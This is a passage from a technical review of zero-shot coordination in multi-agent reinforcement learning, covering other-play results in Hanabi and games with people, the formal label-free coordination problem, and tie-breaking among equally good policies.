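|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32 points, with almost no loss in self-play. In the lever game, by contrast, a policy that independently trained agents can match has to give up a tenth of the reward. Hanabi evidently has strategies that treat the colours alike and still score about 24 points, but self-play training does not favour them.

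On its own, the auxiliary task helped slightly more than other-play did, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they can infer about their cards, which is the same for every agent. Together, the two changes shrink the SP-XP gap to two points. Hu and colleagues had also tried training agents in successive levels of reasoning and in populations, but neither method produced agents that coordinated well with strangers.

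The last column leaves out the worst model, which raises the average for SAD with other-play from 15.32 to 18.28. Twelve models make 132 cross-play pairings, counting both orders of play, and the worst model is in 22 of them. Its pairings with the other eleven models must therefore have averaged only about half a point, though it scored close to 24 with its training partner. The worst of the models trained with the auxiliary task alone did just as badly. With both other-play and the auxiliary task, the worst model still averaged about 20.

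*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams drawn from the twelve SAD models with other-play lost all three lives in 30.8 percent of cross-play games. The paper scores such games as zero, so the games the teams survived averaged about 22 points. Agents from different training runs therefore played nearly as well as agents trained together, as long as they didn't misread so many signals that they lost all three lives.

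### Larger networks and a code that survived

With other-play alone, cross-play scores depended heavily on the network's design. The smallest design has one ordinary layer followed by two layers that carry memory from turn to turn. The three models with this design coordinated almost perfectly. Larger designs add a second ordinary layer, a shortcut past the memory layers, or both. As network size increased, the agents began to settle on different strategies and their cross-play scores fell.

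Hu and colleagues did not test the cause of this effect, but it has at least two plausible explanations. A larger network can represent more strategies, including more that treat the colours alike, so separate runs could more easily learn different ones. This would resemble the Rainbow agents, whose short memory seems to have left them few codes to learn. The other possibility is that a larger network has more capacity to treat each colour separately. Muglich and colleagues point out that other-play does not force a network to be symmetry-equivariant, so the network has to learn from experience that the five colours work alike. With three seeds per design, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations or measure the size of the effect precisely.

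The agents' play favours the first explanation. Among the models trained with SAD and other-play, Hu and colleagues compared the one with the best cross-play score to its worst partner. The best model mostly uses a colour hint to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow a card down before a rank hint identifies it. Experienced human players don't usually play this way, but they can easily follow it. The worst partner treats any colour hint as an instruction to play the fifth card in the hand.

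When these two agents play together, the first may hint blue to protect a valuable card, and the second responds by playing its fifth card. If that card doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses a life, and the game ends after three such mistakes.

Other-play cannot remove this code by rearranging the colours. If red becomes green, a red hint becomes a green hint, and it still means "play the fifth card". Relabelling therefore doesn't lower the code's score in training, or the score of the best model's very different use of colour hints. It could distinguish between the two conventions only if colour hints and rank hints were interchangeable, and the rules of Hanabi treat them differently. Other-play removes conventions that depend on which colour a player names, but not those in which a hint of any colour has the same meaning, which can be just as secret. For this reason, Treutlein and colleagues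 suspect that the remaining gap of more than eight points reflects a fault in the method and not just imperfect training.

### Games with people

The theory does not guarantee that other-play agents will cooperate well with humans, because humans do not train with other-play. Hu and colleagues tested this with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order, and knew nothing about how either bot worked. The other-play bot had the best cross-play score among the models trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task. The self-play bot had the best cross-play score among those available from earlier work.

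The order of the cards makes a large difference in Hanabi, and some deals are impossible to win. To make the comparison fair, two different people played each deck, one with each bot. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |

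The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. If the bots were equally good, the chance of it winning at least 15 of the 18 untied decks would be about 0.4 percent. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its size is uncertain with so few games.

A bot with a high cross-play score may still play badly with people, because agents trained from different seeds can share habits that humans lack. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their seed, not far below the 22.07 of the best method in the Hanabi experiment, but it lost all its lives in 17 of its 20 games with people.

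A larger test the following year was less favourable to other-play. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues compared the same kind of other-play bot with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each bot. Scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. SmartBot's rules draw on conventions that people commonly use, whereas other-play only keeps an agent from adopting arbitrary conventions and cannot teach it the ones people already share. An earlier hand-written program had also averaged about 15 points with people, so the other-play bot's 15.75 was more of an advance over self-play than over older approaches.

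Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, then ran a study with 241 people and eight kinds of bot. In games among AI agents of many different types, the other-play bot had the highest average score of the eight, 16.4 points, but people gave it low ratings for teamwork. One possible reason is that about 1.2 percent of its moves were attempts to play a card it could have known was unplayable, which was among the highest rates. These rare moves drew 43 percent of the complaints about cards the bot had played, which participants made by pressing a button when a move seemed questionable.

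### Supplying the symmetries

The main limitation of other-play is that the designer must supply the symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, where anyone who knows the rules can see that the colours are interchangeable. Having many symmetries is not an obstacle either, because training draws only one at random for each agent in each game.

Finding the symmetries of an unfamiliar task is much harder. Treutlein and colleagues note that it is in general as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical except for their node names. Muglich and colleagues write that some symmetries may be impossible to know in large, realistic settings. Hu and colleagues left the search for symmetries to future work, and *Expected Return Symmetries* addressed it five years later.

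Mistakes in the list can undo the benefit of the method. Suppose a designer overlooks that lever 9 is interchangeable with the other eight better levers, and supplies only the reorderings of levers 1 to 8. Other-play then treats lever 9 as unique and, because it pays 1, chooses it over the odd lever. If a second designer overlooks a different lever, their agents will choose that one. The two designers' agents will earn nothing when paired with each other, even though each designer saw a perfect score of 1 in training.

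The opposite mistake is almost as harmful. If a designer wrongly declares all ten levers interchangeable, training reshuffles all ten, and no policy can average more than about 0.1. The agents then have no reason to learn to pull the odd lever, the only one that strangers could have agreed on.

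## The label-free coordination problem defined, 2021

Hu and colleagues argued for other-play on the grounds that designers share no labels, but relied on an intuitive idea of what this means. Treutlein and colleagues defined it exactly, so that one can calculate how well a training method does without shared labels and prove that one method beats another. Their definition amounts to an imaginary experiment in which a referee gives each designer a copy of the task with shuffled names. Each designer trains agents on their own copy, and the referee then translates the agents back to a common set of names and lets them play together.

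### When two tasks are the same

Suppose one programmer stores the ten levers with the odd one last and another stores it first. These are different Dec-POMDPs, because if both players pull lever 10, they earn 0.9 in the first and 1 in the second. But they are the same game, because renaming the levers turns one version into the other.

An isomorphism f from a task D to a task E is a complete renaming of this kind. It consists of one-to-one maps, which pair every item in D with exactly one item in E and leave nothing over:

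- one map from the agents of D to the agents of E;
- one map from the states of D to the states of E;
- for each agent i, a map from its actions in D to the actions of agent f(i), its counterpart in E;
- for each agent i, a map from its observations in D to the observations of agent f(i).

Both tasks must last the same number of steps, and the conditions for a symmetry must now hold between the two tasks, for all states s and s′, joint actions a and joint observations o:

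- P_D(s′ | s, a) = P_E(f(s′) | f(s), f(a)) for transitions;
- Ω_D(o | s, a) = Ω_E(f(o) | f(s), f(a)) for observations;
- R_D(s, a) = R_E(f(s), f(a)) for rewards;
- b_D(s) = b_E(f(s)) for starting states.

For the two programmers' lever games, let f swap the numbers 1 and 10 for both players and leave the other levers unchanged. The game has one state and no observations, so only the rewards need checking. Pulling lever 10 together earns 0.9 in the first version, and f maps this to pulling lever 1 together, which earns 0.9 in the second. The rewards for all other pairs of levers also match.

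Each player has a separate map for actions, so the two players can number their actions differently even within one version of the game. Crawford's two driving games, which differ only in the words one driver uses, are therefore isomorphic.

The maps stay the same throughout an episode, so a lever keeps its new number and players can still refer back to their earlier actions. The rewards must match exactly, so a copy of the game with every payoff doubled is not isomorphic to the original, even though the same strategies are best in both.

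### Carrying a policy from one labelling to another

An isomorphism also translates policies. If π is a joint policy for D, then f(π) is the joint policy for E in which each agent does what its counterpart in D would do, with everything renamed:

f(π)_{f(i)}(f(a) | f(τ)) = π_i(a | τ).

Here a is an action of agent i and τ is that agent's history. Hu and colleagues used the same formula for symmetries, except that this version converts a policy for one task into a policy for another and keeps track of which agent is which. In the example, it turns "always pull lever 10" into "always pull lever 1".

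As with symmetries, renaming leaves the return unchanged, so J_E(f(π)) = J_D(π). The choice of labels therefore doesn't affect the return of a team that trains together. It matters only when agents trained under different labels are paired.

Two versions of a task, D and E, usually have more than one isomorphism between them. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a task to itself, and an isomorphism followed by a symmetry is another isomorphism. Treutlein and colleagues prove that any two isomorphisms from D to E differ by exactly one symmetry, so combining any one of them with each symmetry gives them all. The lever game has 725,760 symmetries, because the nine better levers can be reordered in 362,880 ways, with or without exchanging the two players. Two numbered versions of the game therefore have 725,760 isomorphisms between them, and the payoffs don't show which one matches each number to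 the right lever.

### What counts as a learning algorithm

Treutlein and colleagues define a learning algorithm σ as a map from a task D to a probability distribution σ(D) over its joint policies. A training run draws one joint policy from this distribution. When σ is self-play and D is the lever game, each of the better levers has a probability of about 1/9 of being the one both agents learn to pull.

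With the program and random seed both fixed, a run always ends with the same joint policy, so σ(D) is the distribution over joint policies when the seed is random. Two people who run the same algorithm with independent seeds therefore get two independent samples from σ(D).

This definition is very broad. It includes planning methods, which work out a policy from the rules instead of learning it from experience, algorithms that always return the same policy, and even a list with a ready-made policy for every task. The algorithm may also use labels freely, but the random relabelling removes the benefit of doing so. Harsanyi and Selten instead required the solution itself to be independent of labels.

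### The game between principals

The players in the label-free coordination game, or LFC game, are principals, the parties that train agents and send them to play. There is one principal for each agent in the task. With two agents, the game goes as follows:

1. The referee takes a task D and independently draws two relabelled versions of it, D₁ and D₂. All versions use the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on as names, and each version is equally likely.
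2. The first principal applies a learning algorithm σ₁ to D₁ and obtains a joint policy π. The second applies σ₂ to D₂ and obtains ρ. Neither principal knows the other's version.
3. The referee draws an isomorphism f₁ from D₁ to D and an isomorphism f₂ from D₂ to D, each at random from all those that fit, and uses them to translate π and ρ.
4. The referee keeps the first agent of f₁(π) and the second agent of f₂(ρ), and discards the other two.
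5. The two remaining agents play D together, and both principals receive the team's reward.

The payoff is the average result:

U(σ₁, σ₂) = E [ J_D( f₁(π)₁, f₂(ρ)₂ ) ],

where E averages over the random versions, the training runs and the translations. With more agents, each additional principal supplies one more.

The lever game has 36,288,000 numbered versions, because there are 3,628,800 ways to match the first player's ten numbers with the second player's, and any of the ten matching pairs can be the odd one. Two principals will almost never receive the same version. Even if they did, they would both know which numbers match, but the referee's random translations could still attach the same number to different levers.

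The agents' names are also random. The first principal always fills the first seat in D, but their own version of the problem may call that seat agent 2. If the seats are interchangeable, the principal cannot tell which of their two agents the referee will keep, so they must train both to play well with an agent they did not train with.

The label-free coordination (LFC) problem is to find the learning algorithm that does best when every principal uses it. For a single task, this means choosing σ to maximise U(σ, σ). For a collection of tasks, it means maximising the average of this value across them. Two genuinely different tasks never share a version, so an algorithm can treat each task separately, and the best algorithm for the collection is also best for each task in it.

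The answer does not depend on which version the referee starts from. Crawford's two driving games therefore both have a value of 1/2 in the LFC problem. Drivers who meet head-on do better in Crawford's account only because the whole population shares the words "left" and "right". If each driver has private names for the two sides, drivers who meet head-on can do no better than drivers at the crossroads.

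The problem assumes that principals will follow a common recommendation, and one may ask whether any of them would rather depart from it. If their roles are interchangeable, none would. Suppose σ is the best common algorithm, but one of two principals could earn more by switching alone to σ′. Both could then adopt a mixed algorithm, which applies σ′ with a small probability p and σ otherwise. They would earn

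(1 − p)² U(σ, σ) + 2p(1 − p) U(σ′, σ) + p² U(σ′, σ′).

When p is small enough, the last term is negligible and the total exceeds U(σ, σ). The mixture would then be a better common algorithm than σ, which contradicts the assumption. Treutlein and colleagues adapted this proof from a similar result for ordinary games.

### The ten levers as an LFC game

Three simple algorithms show what the payoff formula rewards. The first is "pull lever number 1". For each principal, number 1 is equally likely to stand for any of the ten levers, so the two agents pull one of 100 equally likely combinations. Nine of these give a payoff of 1, one gives 0.9 and the rest give 0. The average is 9.9/100 = 0.099, the same as for pulling levers at random. An agent with this rule often fails even with its own training partner, because their version of the game may number the two players' levers differently.

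The second algorithm is "pull the first of the best-paying levers". It finds the nine matching pairs that pay 1 and chooses the pair in which the first player's lever has the lowest number. This earns 1 in training under every labelling. But the numbering is random, so each principal is equally likely to choose any of the nine levers, and the two agents match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 1/9.

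The third is "pull the lever with a unique payoff". Every version has exactly one matching pair that pays 0.9, and every isomorphism translates it to the odd lever in D. Both agents always pull that lever and earn 0.9.

No algorithm averages more than 0.9. When an agent picks any lever but the odd one, the referee's random translations make its pick equally likely to be any of the nine better levers, so agents that sometimes avoid the odd lever average less than 0.9.

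### A more general form of other-play

Other-play as Hu and colleagues defined it applies a single relabelling to both players' actions. This works if the two players already number their levers alike, but many relabelled versions of a game don't have this property. Consider three levers numbered as follows:

| Player 1's lever | Matching lever for player 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
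| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

Swapping levers 1 and 2 for player 1 and levers 2 and 3 for player 2 exchanges the first two rows. No single relabelling for both players can do this, because it would have to leave the odd pair unchanged. Levers 3 and 1 would keep their numbers, and so would lever 2. Under the original definition, the game's only symmetry would be the one that changes nothing. Other-play would then be the same as self-play, and each run would settle on one of the two better pairs.

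Treutlein and colleagues therefore use all the isomorphisms from a task to itself, including those that rename the players' actions differently and those that exchange the players. The generalised objective is

J_OP(π) = E_{φ₁,φ₂} [ J( φ₁(π)₁, φ₂(π)₂ ) ],

where φ₁ and φ₂ are independent random symmetries of this wider kind. If φ₁ exchanges the players, the first seat goes to a relabelled copy of the second agent's policy.

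Exchanging players has an odd consequence, which Treutlein and colleagues demonstrate with a small game. One can picture it as two cars at a crossroads, each of which either waits or goes:

| | Second car waits | Second car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First car waits** | −0.5 | 1 |
| **First car goes** | 1 | −1 |

In self-play, the agents learn that one car waits and the other goes, which earns 1 every time. But the cars are interchangeable, so which of them waits is arbitrary. In other-play, each car is equally likely to receive the rule "wait" or the rule "go". Half the time one waits and the other goes, a quarter of the time both wait, and a quarter of the time both go, so they earn 1/8 on average. They would earn less if both always waited or both always went.

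The cars can improve on this by choosing at random with unequal probabilities. If each waits with probability x, the average reward is 4x − 3.5x² − 1. Its maximum is 1/7, at x = 4/7. Waiting is slightly more likely than going because the cars do less harm when both wait than when both go.

An ordinary Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, but in this game every deterministic policy scores below the other-play optimum. The generalised objective is therefore not equivalent to self-play in a modified task. Hu and colleagues could train with an ordinary self-play algorithm by putting a translation layer between each agent and the game, but that approach doesn't work once symmetries can exchange players. Treutlein and colleagues instead used a policy gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. They saw no clear way to use methods that estimate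 the value of each action.

The generalised objective closely matches the LFC game. Drawing a random isomorphism from D₁ to D has the same effect as applying one fixed isomorphism and then a random symmetry of D. The referee therefore relabels trained agents in the same way that other-play relabels them during training. If an algorithm always produces the same joint policy, apart from relabelling, its LFC payoff equals the other-play value of that policy. If separate runs can produce policies that differ in other ways, the payoff also depends on how well those policies work together.

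### Different seeds and different labels

Experiments rarely follow the LFC game exactly, and researchers usually change only the seed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, follow earlier work in simulating unfamiliar partners this way. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) likewise uses eight seeds per environment to get a varied set of partners.

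A new seed changes the random choices in a run but not the order in which the software stores the levers. Lever 7 is the same lever in every run, so the agents still share labels. An algorithm that uses those labels can score well, but it would lose this advantage if separate developers trained the agents. A programmer can introduce such a dependence by accident, because many standard functions for finding the largest number in a list return the first one if several are tied. A method that calculated the value of every lever exactly and then used such a function would choose the first of the tied levers in every run. It would get a perfect cross-play score only because every run used the same storage order.

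Sharing a seed does not make up for missing labels either. *Expected Return Symmetries* rules out any agreement on seeds, but the LFC game allows it, because a learning algorithm may always return the same policy for the same task. Suppose both principals run self-play with the same seed on their own randomly numbered versions of the lever game. Each run ends on one of the better levers, but which one depends on the numbering, so the agents match only one time in nine.

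An algorithm is equivariant if relabelling a task and then translating the trained policies back leaves the distribution over policies unchanged. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the LFC payoff of such an algorithm equals its average cross-play score over independent runs on any single version of the task, so changing only the seed is enough to measure it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that typical neural-network training is equivariant. Such networks usually represent each action by its own position in a list, and the random starting weights favour no position. For training to be equivariant, the learning steps must also treat all positions alike. An equivariant algorithm is not necessarily a good one, since self-play can be equivariant and still coordinate badly with independently trained partners.

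In their experiments, Treutlein and colleagues trained every policy on the same version of a game. At the start of each test episode, they drew a random symmetry for each agent and used it to translate that agent's observations and actions. The score was the average over pairs of agents from different runs, with 2,048 episodes per pair. For an equivariant algorithm, this gives the same expected score as pairing the agents unchanged, but with less noise, because it averages over all the relabelled forms of a policy instead of only the one that the run happened to find.

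If an algorithm is not equivariant, random symmetries remove only some of the advantage of shared labels. The table compares the two tests with the LFC game for a version in which the odd lever is number 10 for both players:

| Algorithm | Same numbering in every run | Same numbering, then random symmetries | LFC game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull lever number 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| Pull lever number 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.099 |
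| Pull the first of the best-paying levers | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Pull the lever with a unique payoff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Self-play with a new seed for each run | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Random symmetries correctly lower the score of "pull the first of the best-paying levers" from 1 to 0.111. They do not lower the score of "pull lever number 10", because no symmetry moves the odd lever. That algorithm therefore scores as well as one that finds the odd lever from the payoffs, although it would do no better than random if the levers were numbered differently.

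To rule out such cases, one can shuffle all the labels once before each training run and undo the shuffle before testing. Treutlein and colleagues show that the average score is then exactly the LFC payoff. Unlike their shortcut, this test does not require a list of the task's symmetries, because any shuffle of the labels works.

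## Why other-play can fail, and what tie-breaking costs, 2021

Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was the best learning rule designers could agree on. An exact definition of the label-free coordination (LFC) problem let Treutlein and colleagues check this, and they found a game with two levers and two rounds in which the claim fails. In that game, separate runs of other-play can learn two different policies that both have the highest possible other-play value but do badly when paired with each other. Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a rule for choosing between such policies, and they proved that no other algorithm does better in the LFC problem. But the repair requires an arbitrary agreement between the principals, which convinced them that the problem itself needed revising.

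### The two-stage lever game

Two agents play a game with two rounds. In each round, each agent pulls one of two levers, and the team earns 1 if both pull the same lever and loses 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

The game has four symmetries, since one can swap the levers, the agents, both or neither. Other-play searches for the best policy that treats the levers alike and the agents alike. In the first round, the only such policy is for each agent to pull each lever with probability 1/2. The agents then match half the time, so they earn 0 on average in that round.

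After a match, both agents can identify the lever they pulled. Suppose each repeats it with probability r and otherwise switches to the other lever. They match again if both repeat or both switch, so the second round earns

r² + (1 − r)² − 2r(1 − r) = (2r − 1)².

This equals 1 if the agents always repeat (r = 1) or always switch (r = 0), and is lower for any r in between.

After a miss, each agent can stay with its own lever or move to its partner's. They match only if one stays and the other moves. If each stays with probability p, the second round earns

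2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(2p − 1)².

The best they can do is toss a coin (p = 1/2) and earn 0 on average.

Two policies therefore tie for the highest other-play value. Both pull at random in the first round and again after a miss, but one repeats after a match and the other switches. The table shows what each pairing earns over both rounds:

| Pairing | Total if round one is a match | Average total if round one is a miss | Overall average |
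|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents repeat | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Both agents switch | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| One repeats, one switches | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

Random relabelling cannot break this tie, because each relabelling lasts for the whole game. Swapping the levers turns an agent that repeats lever 1 into one that repeats lever 2, but no relabelling turns an agent that repeats into one that switches. A Hanabi code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card" survives other-play for the same reason.

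If each run learns "repeat" with probability α and "switch" otherwise, the average cross-play score is ½(2α − 1)². The score is 1/2 if every run learns the same policy. If the two policies are equally likely, it is 0, the same average that agents would get by pulling levers at random in both rounds.

This does not show up in the training scores, because every run earns 1/2 with its own partner. *Expected Return Symmetries* explains why in general terms. The other-play score measures how well a policy works with relabelled copies of itself, but an equally good policy may not be one of those copies.

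Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play falls short in this game whenever it can produce both policies. Their result covers even an algorithm that always learns "repeat" under one numbering of the levers and "switch" under another, so agreeing on a random seed does not solve the problem here either.

### Three, four and ten levers

Adding a third lever removes the tie, and *Expected Return Symmetries* uses this version as a test. The agents again choose at random in the first round and match one time in three. As in Crawford and Haller's repeated game, agents that match should repeat their choice, because the other two levers look the same, and agents that miss should switch to the one lever neither has pulled. Each case has a single best response, so the agents always match in the second round.

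The paper reports an expected return of 4/3 for this policy. That figure fits the rewards in the paper's formula, 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, which give 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The accompanying text gives the rewards as 1 and −1, which would make the return (1/3 − 2/3) + 1 = 2/3 but would not change the best policy.

The tie disappears only if the agents are interchangeable. Agents with fixed roles would have three equally good plans after a miss: meet at the first agent's lever, at the second agent's, or at the untouched one. *Expected Return Symmetries* counts only the six reorderings of the levers as symmetries, which would allow all three plans. But its agents learn one shared set of action values, so both follow the same rule and only the untouched lever works as a meeting point.

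With four levers there is again a tie, this time after the agents have pulled different levers. They can both choose at random between the two levers they have pulled, or both choose at random between the two they haven't. Either plan succeeds half the time, but an agent following one plan never picks the same lever as an agent following the other. With five or more levers there is no such tie, because returning to the levers already pulled is the better plan.

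Treutlein and colleagues use a ten-lever version to compare other-play with Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which also requires a solution to stay the same under every symmetry. One way to apply the theory is to split each player into separate decision-makers, one for every history the player might have seen. The levers can then be relabelled differently in each round, so an agent can no longer identify "the lever we matched on". Under the theory, both players therefore pull at random in both rounds. They earn −1.6 on average, compared with −0.7 for the other-play policy, which repeats a lever after a match. The theory would also prevent players from learning what each other's messages mean.

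Other-play thus has too few symmetries in the two-lever game, so the agents can still coordinate in arbitrary ways. Harsanyi and Selten's approach has too many, so the agents cannot use what they have just learned. Treutlein and colleagues left open whether some definition in between would avoid both faults. The wider class of symmetries in *Expected Return Symmetries* does not solve the problem, because "repeat" and "switch" remain separate there too.

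### Choosing among equally good policies

Treutlein and colleagues' own solution keeps the symmetries as they are and adds a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy a score. The function has to meet three conditions:

- It gives a policy and its relabelled versions the same score, including versions for a relabelled copy of the task.
- It gives different scores to policies that are not relabelled versions of each other.
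- One of the policies with the highest other-play value has the top score among them.

*Other-play with tie-breaking* means choosing, from all the policies with the highest other-play value, the one with the highest score. In the two-stage game, the score could be the correlation between an agent's actions in the two rounds, which would favour "repeat". To cover any task without a special rule for each, Treutlein and colleagues used a neural network with random weights. A principal applies it as follows:

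1. Train K policies with other-play, using a new seed for each.
2. Let each policy play many games with itself, with an independent random symmetry applied to each agent.
3. Remove the labels from the record of each game. The first action to appear becomes 0, the next new action becomes 1, and so on, and an action that appears again keeps its number.
4. Feed each record into the random network, which turns it into a single number. Do this with the agents in both orders and take the average.
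5. Average these numbers over all the games a policy has played, and keep the policy with the highest result.

The network is never trained, so its outputs carry no information about good play. It works like a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a seemingly random number that is always the same for the same data. All the principals must use the network with identical weights.

In the two-stage game, a record has four actions, two from each round. If both agents pull lever 2 and then repeat, the record 2, 2, 2, 2 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. If they pull lever 2 and then switch, 2, 2, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. Starting with lever 1 gives the same two results. The two policies behave identically after a miss, so games with a miss add the same amount to both scores. The choice between "repeat" and "switch" therefore depends only on whether the random network gives a higher number to 0, 0,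 0, 0 or to 0, 0, 1, 1.

### Why no common algorithm does better

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the LFC problem, and that its payoff equals the highest other-play value of any policy. The label-free value is therefore 0.9 for the ten levers, 1/7 for the two cars at the crossroads, and 1/2 for the two-stage game.

The proof first shows that the method reaches this value. Because the scores do not depend on labels, all principals choose the same policy, apart from relabelling. The LFC payoff is then that policy's other-play value, which is the maximum.

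The second part shows that no other algorithm shared by all principals can achieve a higher return. Suppose they all use some algorithm σ. The referee translates each principal's policy back to the original task, so each agent's policy in that task is a random draw from a mixture. Every labelling was equally likely, so applying a symmetry of the task to the whole mixture leaves it unchanged. The mixture is therefore equivalent to a symmetry-equivariant policy, whose return equals its other-play value and cannot exceed the maximum other-play value.

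The proof also covers principals who use different algorithms, provided that those with interchangeable roles use the same one. The best such assignment of algorithms is always an equilibrium, so no principal can gain by being the only one to switch. The argument is the same as for a single common algorithm.

The condition on interchangeable roles matters because agents with different roles can do better. In the two-stage game, suppose both agents repeat their choice after a match, but after a miss one principal's agent always stays and the other's always moves. They always succeed in the second round, and the team averages 1 instead of 1/2. But the principals would first have to agree on whose agent stays and whose moves, and a single recommendation to both cannot settle that.

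Treutlein and colleagues prove that a random scoring rule meets the three conditions with probability 1 if, apart from relabelling, only finitely many policies tie for the maximum. Their proof covers a rule whose random number depends on the labelled task as well as the record of the game, but the network in their experiments takes only the record as input.

### How many policies to train

Other-play with tie-breaking works only if the preferred policy is among the K that a principal trains. Suppose each run of the two-stage game learns "repeat" or "switch" with equal probability, and the network prefers "repeat". A principal who trains K policies then has no "repeat" policy to choose with probability 1/2ᴷ. The expected cross-play score is

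½(1 − 2/2ᴷ)²,

which is 0 for K = 1, 0.125 for K = 2 and about 0.38 for K = 4.

To test the method, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies with different seeds and divided them into ten groups of 32. Each group stood for one principal, who chose among K of its policies. They repeated the selection with 20 random networks. The measured scores are averages over these networks, with the standard deviation between networks after the ± sign:

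| Policies per principal (K) | Expected score in the idealised case | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.14 ± 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |

The assumption of equal probabilities fits the experiment well, since 51 percent of the 320 policies belonged to one class and 49 percent to the other. But with only ten principals, chance can affect the scores. With K = 1, a split of six policies to four gives an average of −0.03, exactly the measured score. With K = 4, there is about an even chance that all ten groups contain the preferred policy, and the score is then already 0.5. If one group lacks it, the score drops to 0.3.

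Tie-breaking requires K training runs instead of one. This mattered little in the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, where training for both games took about three days in total on a 2017 laptop, but larger tasks may have far more than two incompatible optima. If other-play learned 100 kinds of policy equally often, a principal would need about 460 runs for a 99 percent chance of finding the preferred one. In a game like Hanabi, training also reaches only approximate optima, and the theorem does not cover choosing among policies that are nearly but not exactly tied.

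### The asymmetric lever game

Treutlein and colleagues designed their second game so that no optimal policy would look sensible. It has three levers and three rounds, and as before, the agents see each other's previous action. In each of the first two rounds, the team earns 1 if both agents pull the first lever or both pull the second, and loses 1 otherwise. In the third round, the team earns 1 if the first agent pulls its third lever and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the second agent does.

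The third round is easy and needs no coordination, but it gives the agents different roles, so other-play no longer has to treat them alike. Instead of both choosing at random after a mismatch, one agent stays with its lever and the other switches to it, so they always match in the second round. They earn 0 on average in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 2.

Either agent could be the one to move, and after a match the agents can still repeat or switch, so there are four kinds of optimal policy. Disagreeing about who moves lowers the average score by one point, because it turns a reward of 1 into a loss of 1 in the half of games that start with a miss. Disagreeing about what to do after a match lowers it by another point for the same reason. Two agents that differ on both therefore earn 0.

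In the experiment, 44 percent of the 320 policies had the second agent move after a miss and both agents repeat after a match. The other three kinds made up 21, 19 and 16 percent. Policies from different groups averaged 0.90 without tie-breaking. With tie-breaking, they averaged 1.23 for K = 2, 1.75 for K = 4 and 1.97 for K = 32, the last of which is close to the optimum of 2.

The second agent's choice in the last round doesn't affect the reward, so in principle each way of making that choice gives another optimal policy. Treutlein and colleagues therefore added a bonus for random actions during training. The bonus leads agents to choose uniformly at random wherever their choice has no effect, which leaves fewer policies for the tie-breaker to tell apart.

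One kind of policy was twice as common as any other, so principals could also break the tie without a shared random network by keeping the kind they learn most often, as Treutlein and colleagues mention. This would be useless in the two-stage game, where the split was 163 to 157. It also relies on every principal's training having the same bias, and that bias may depend on details of the software.

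Treutlein and colleagues find none of the four policies reasonable. The first agent's extra task is irrelevant to who should move after a miss, so choosing either agent seems arbitrary. They would prefer a policy in which the agents ignore their difference in roles and toss coins after a miss, as in the two-stage game. If the agents also repeat after a match, this policy earns 1.5.

Without an agreement about who moves after a miss, tossing coins earns as much on average as committing to a rule. Suppose strangers all repeat after a match, but after a miss half expect the first agent to move and half expect the second to. An agent that commits to either rule earns 2 with partners who share it and 1 with the rest, averaging 1.5. An agent that tosses coins earns 1.5 with every partner. But the LFC problem allows principals to agree on a rule, so its optimum is 2, and no optimal algorithm can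 learn the coin-tossing policy.

### The objection to the label-free problem

The aim of zero-shot coordination was to find agents that work with strangers without relying on arbitrary conventions. The LFC problem is meant to capture this by removing the principals' common labels, but they can still share everything else. They can agree on the exact weights of a random network, and an optimal solution takes advantage of this. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that progress on the LFC problem, as Hu and colleagues had conceived it, would not serve the aims of zero-shot coordination.

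The network's choice is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues consider "repeat" the reasonable policy in the two-stage game, but only four of their 20 random networks selected it. The other 16 made the agents abandon a lever right after succeeding with it. Such agents earn the optimal 1/2 with each other, but they would average −1/2 with a person who repeats what worked. This is a serious fault, even though the solution is optimal for the formal problem, because zero-shot coordination is also meant to help AI agents work with people.

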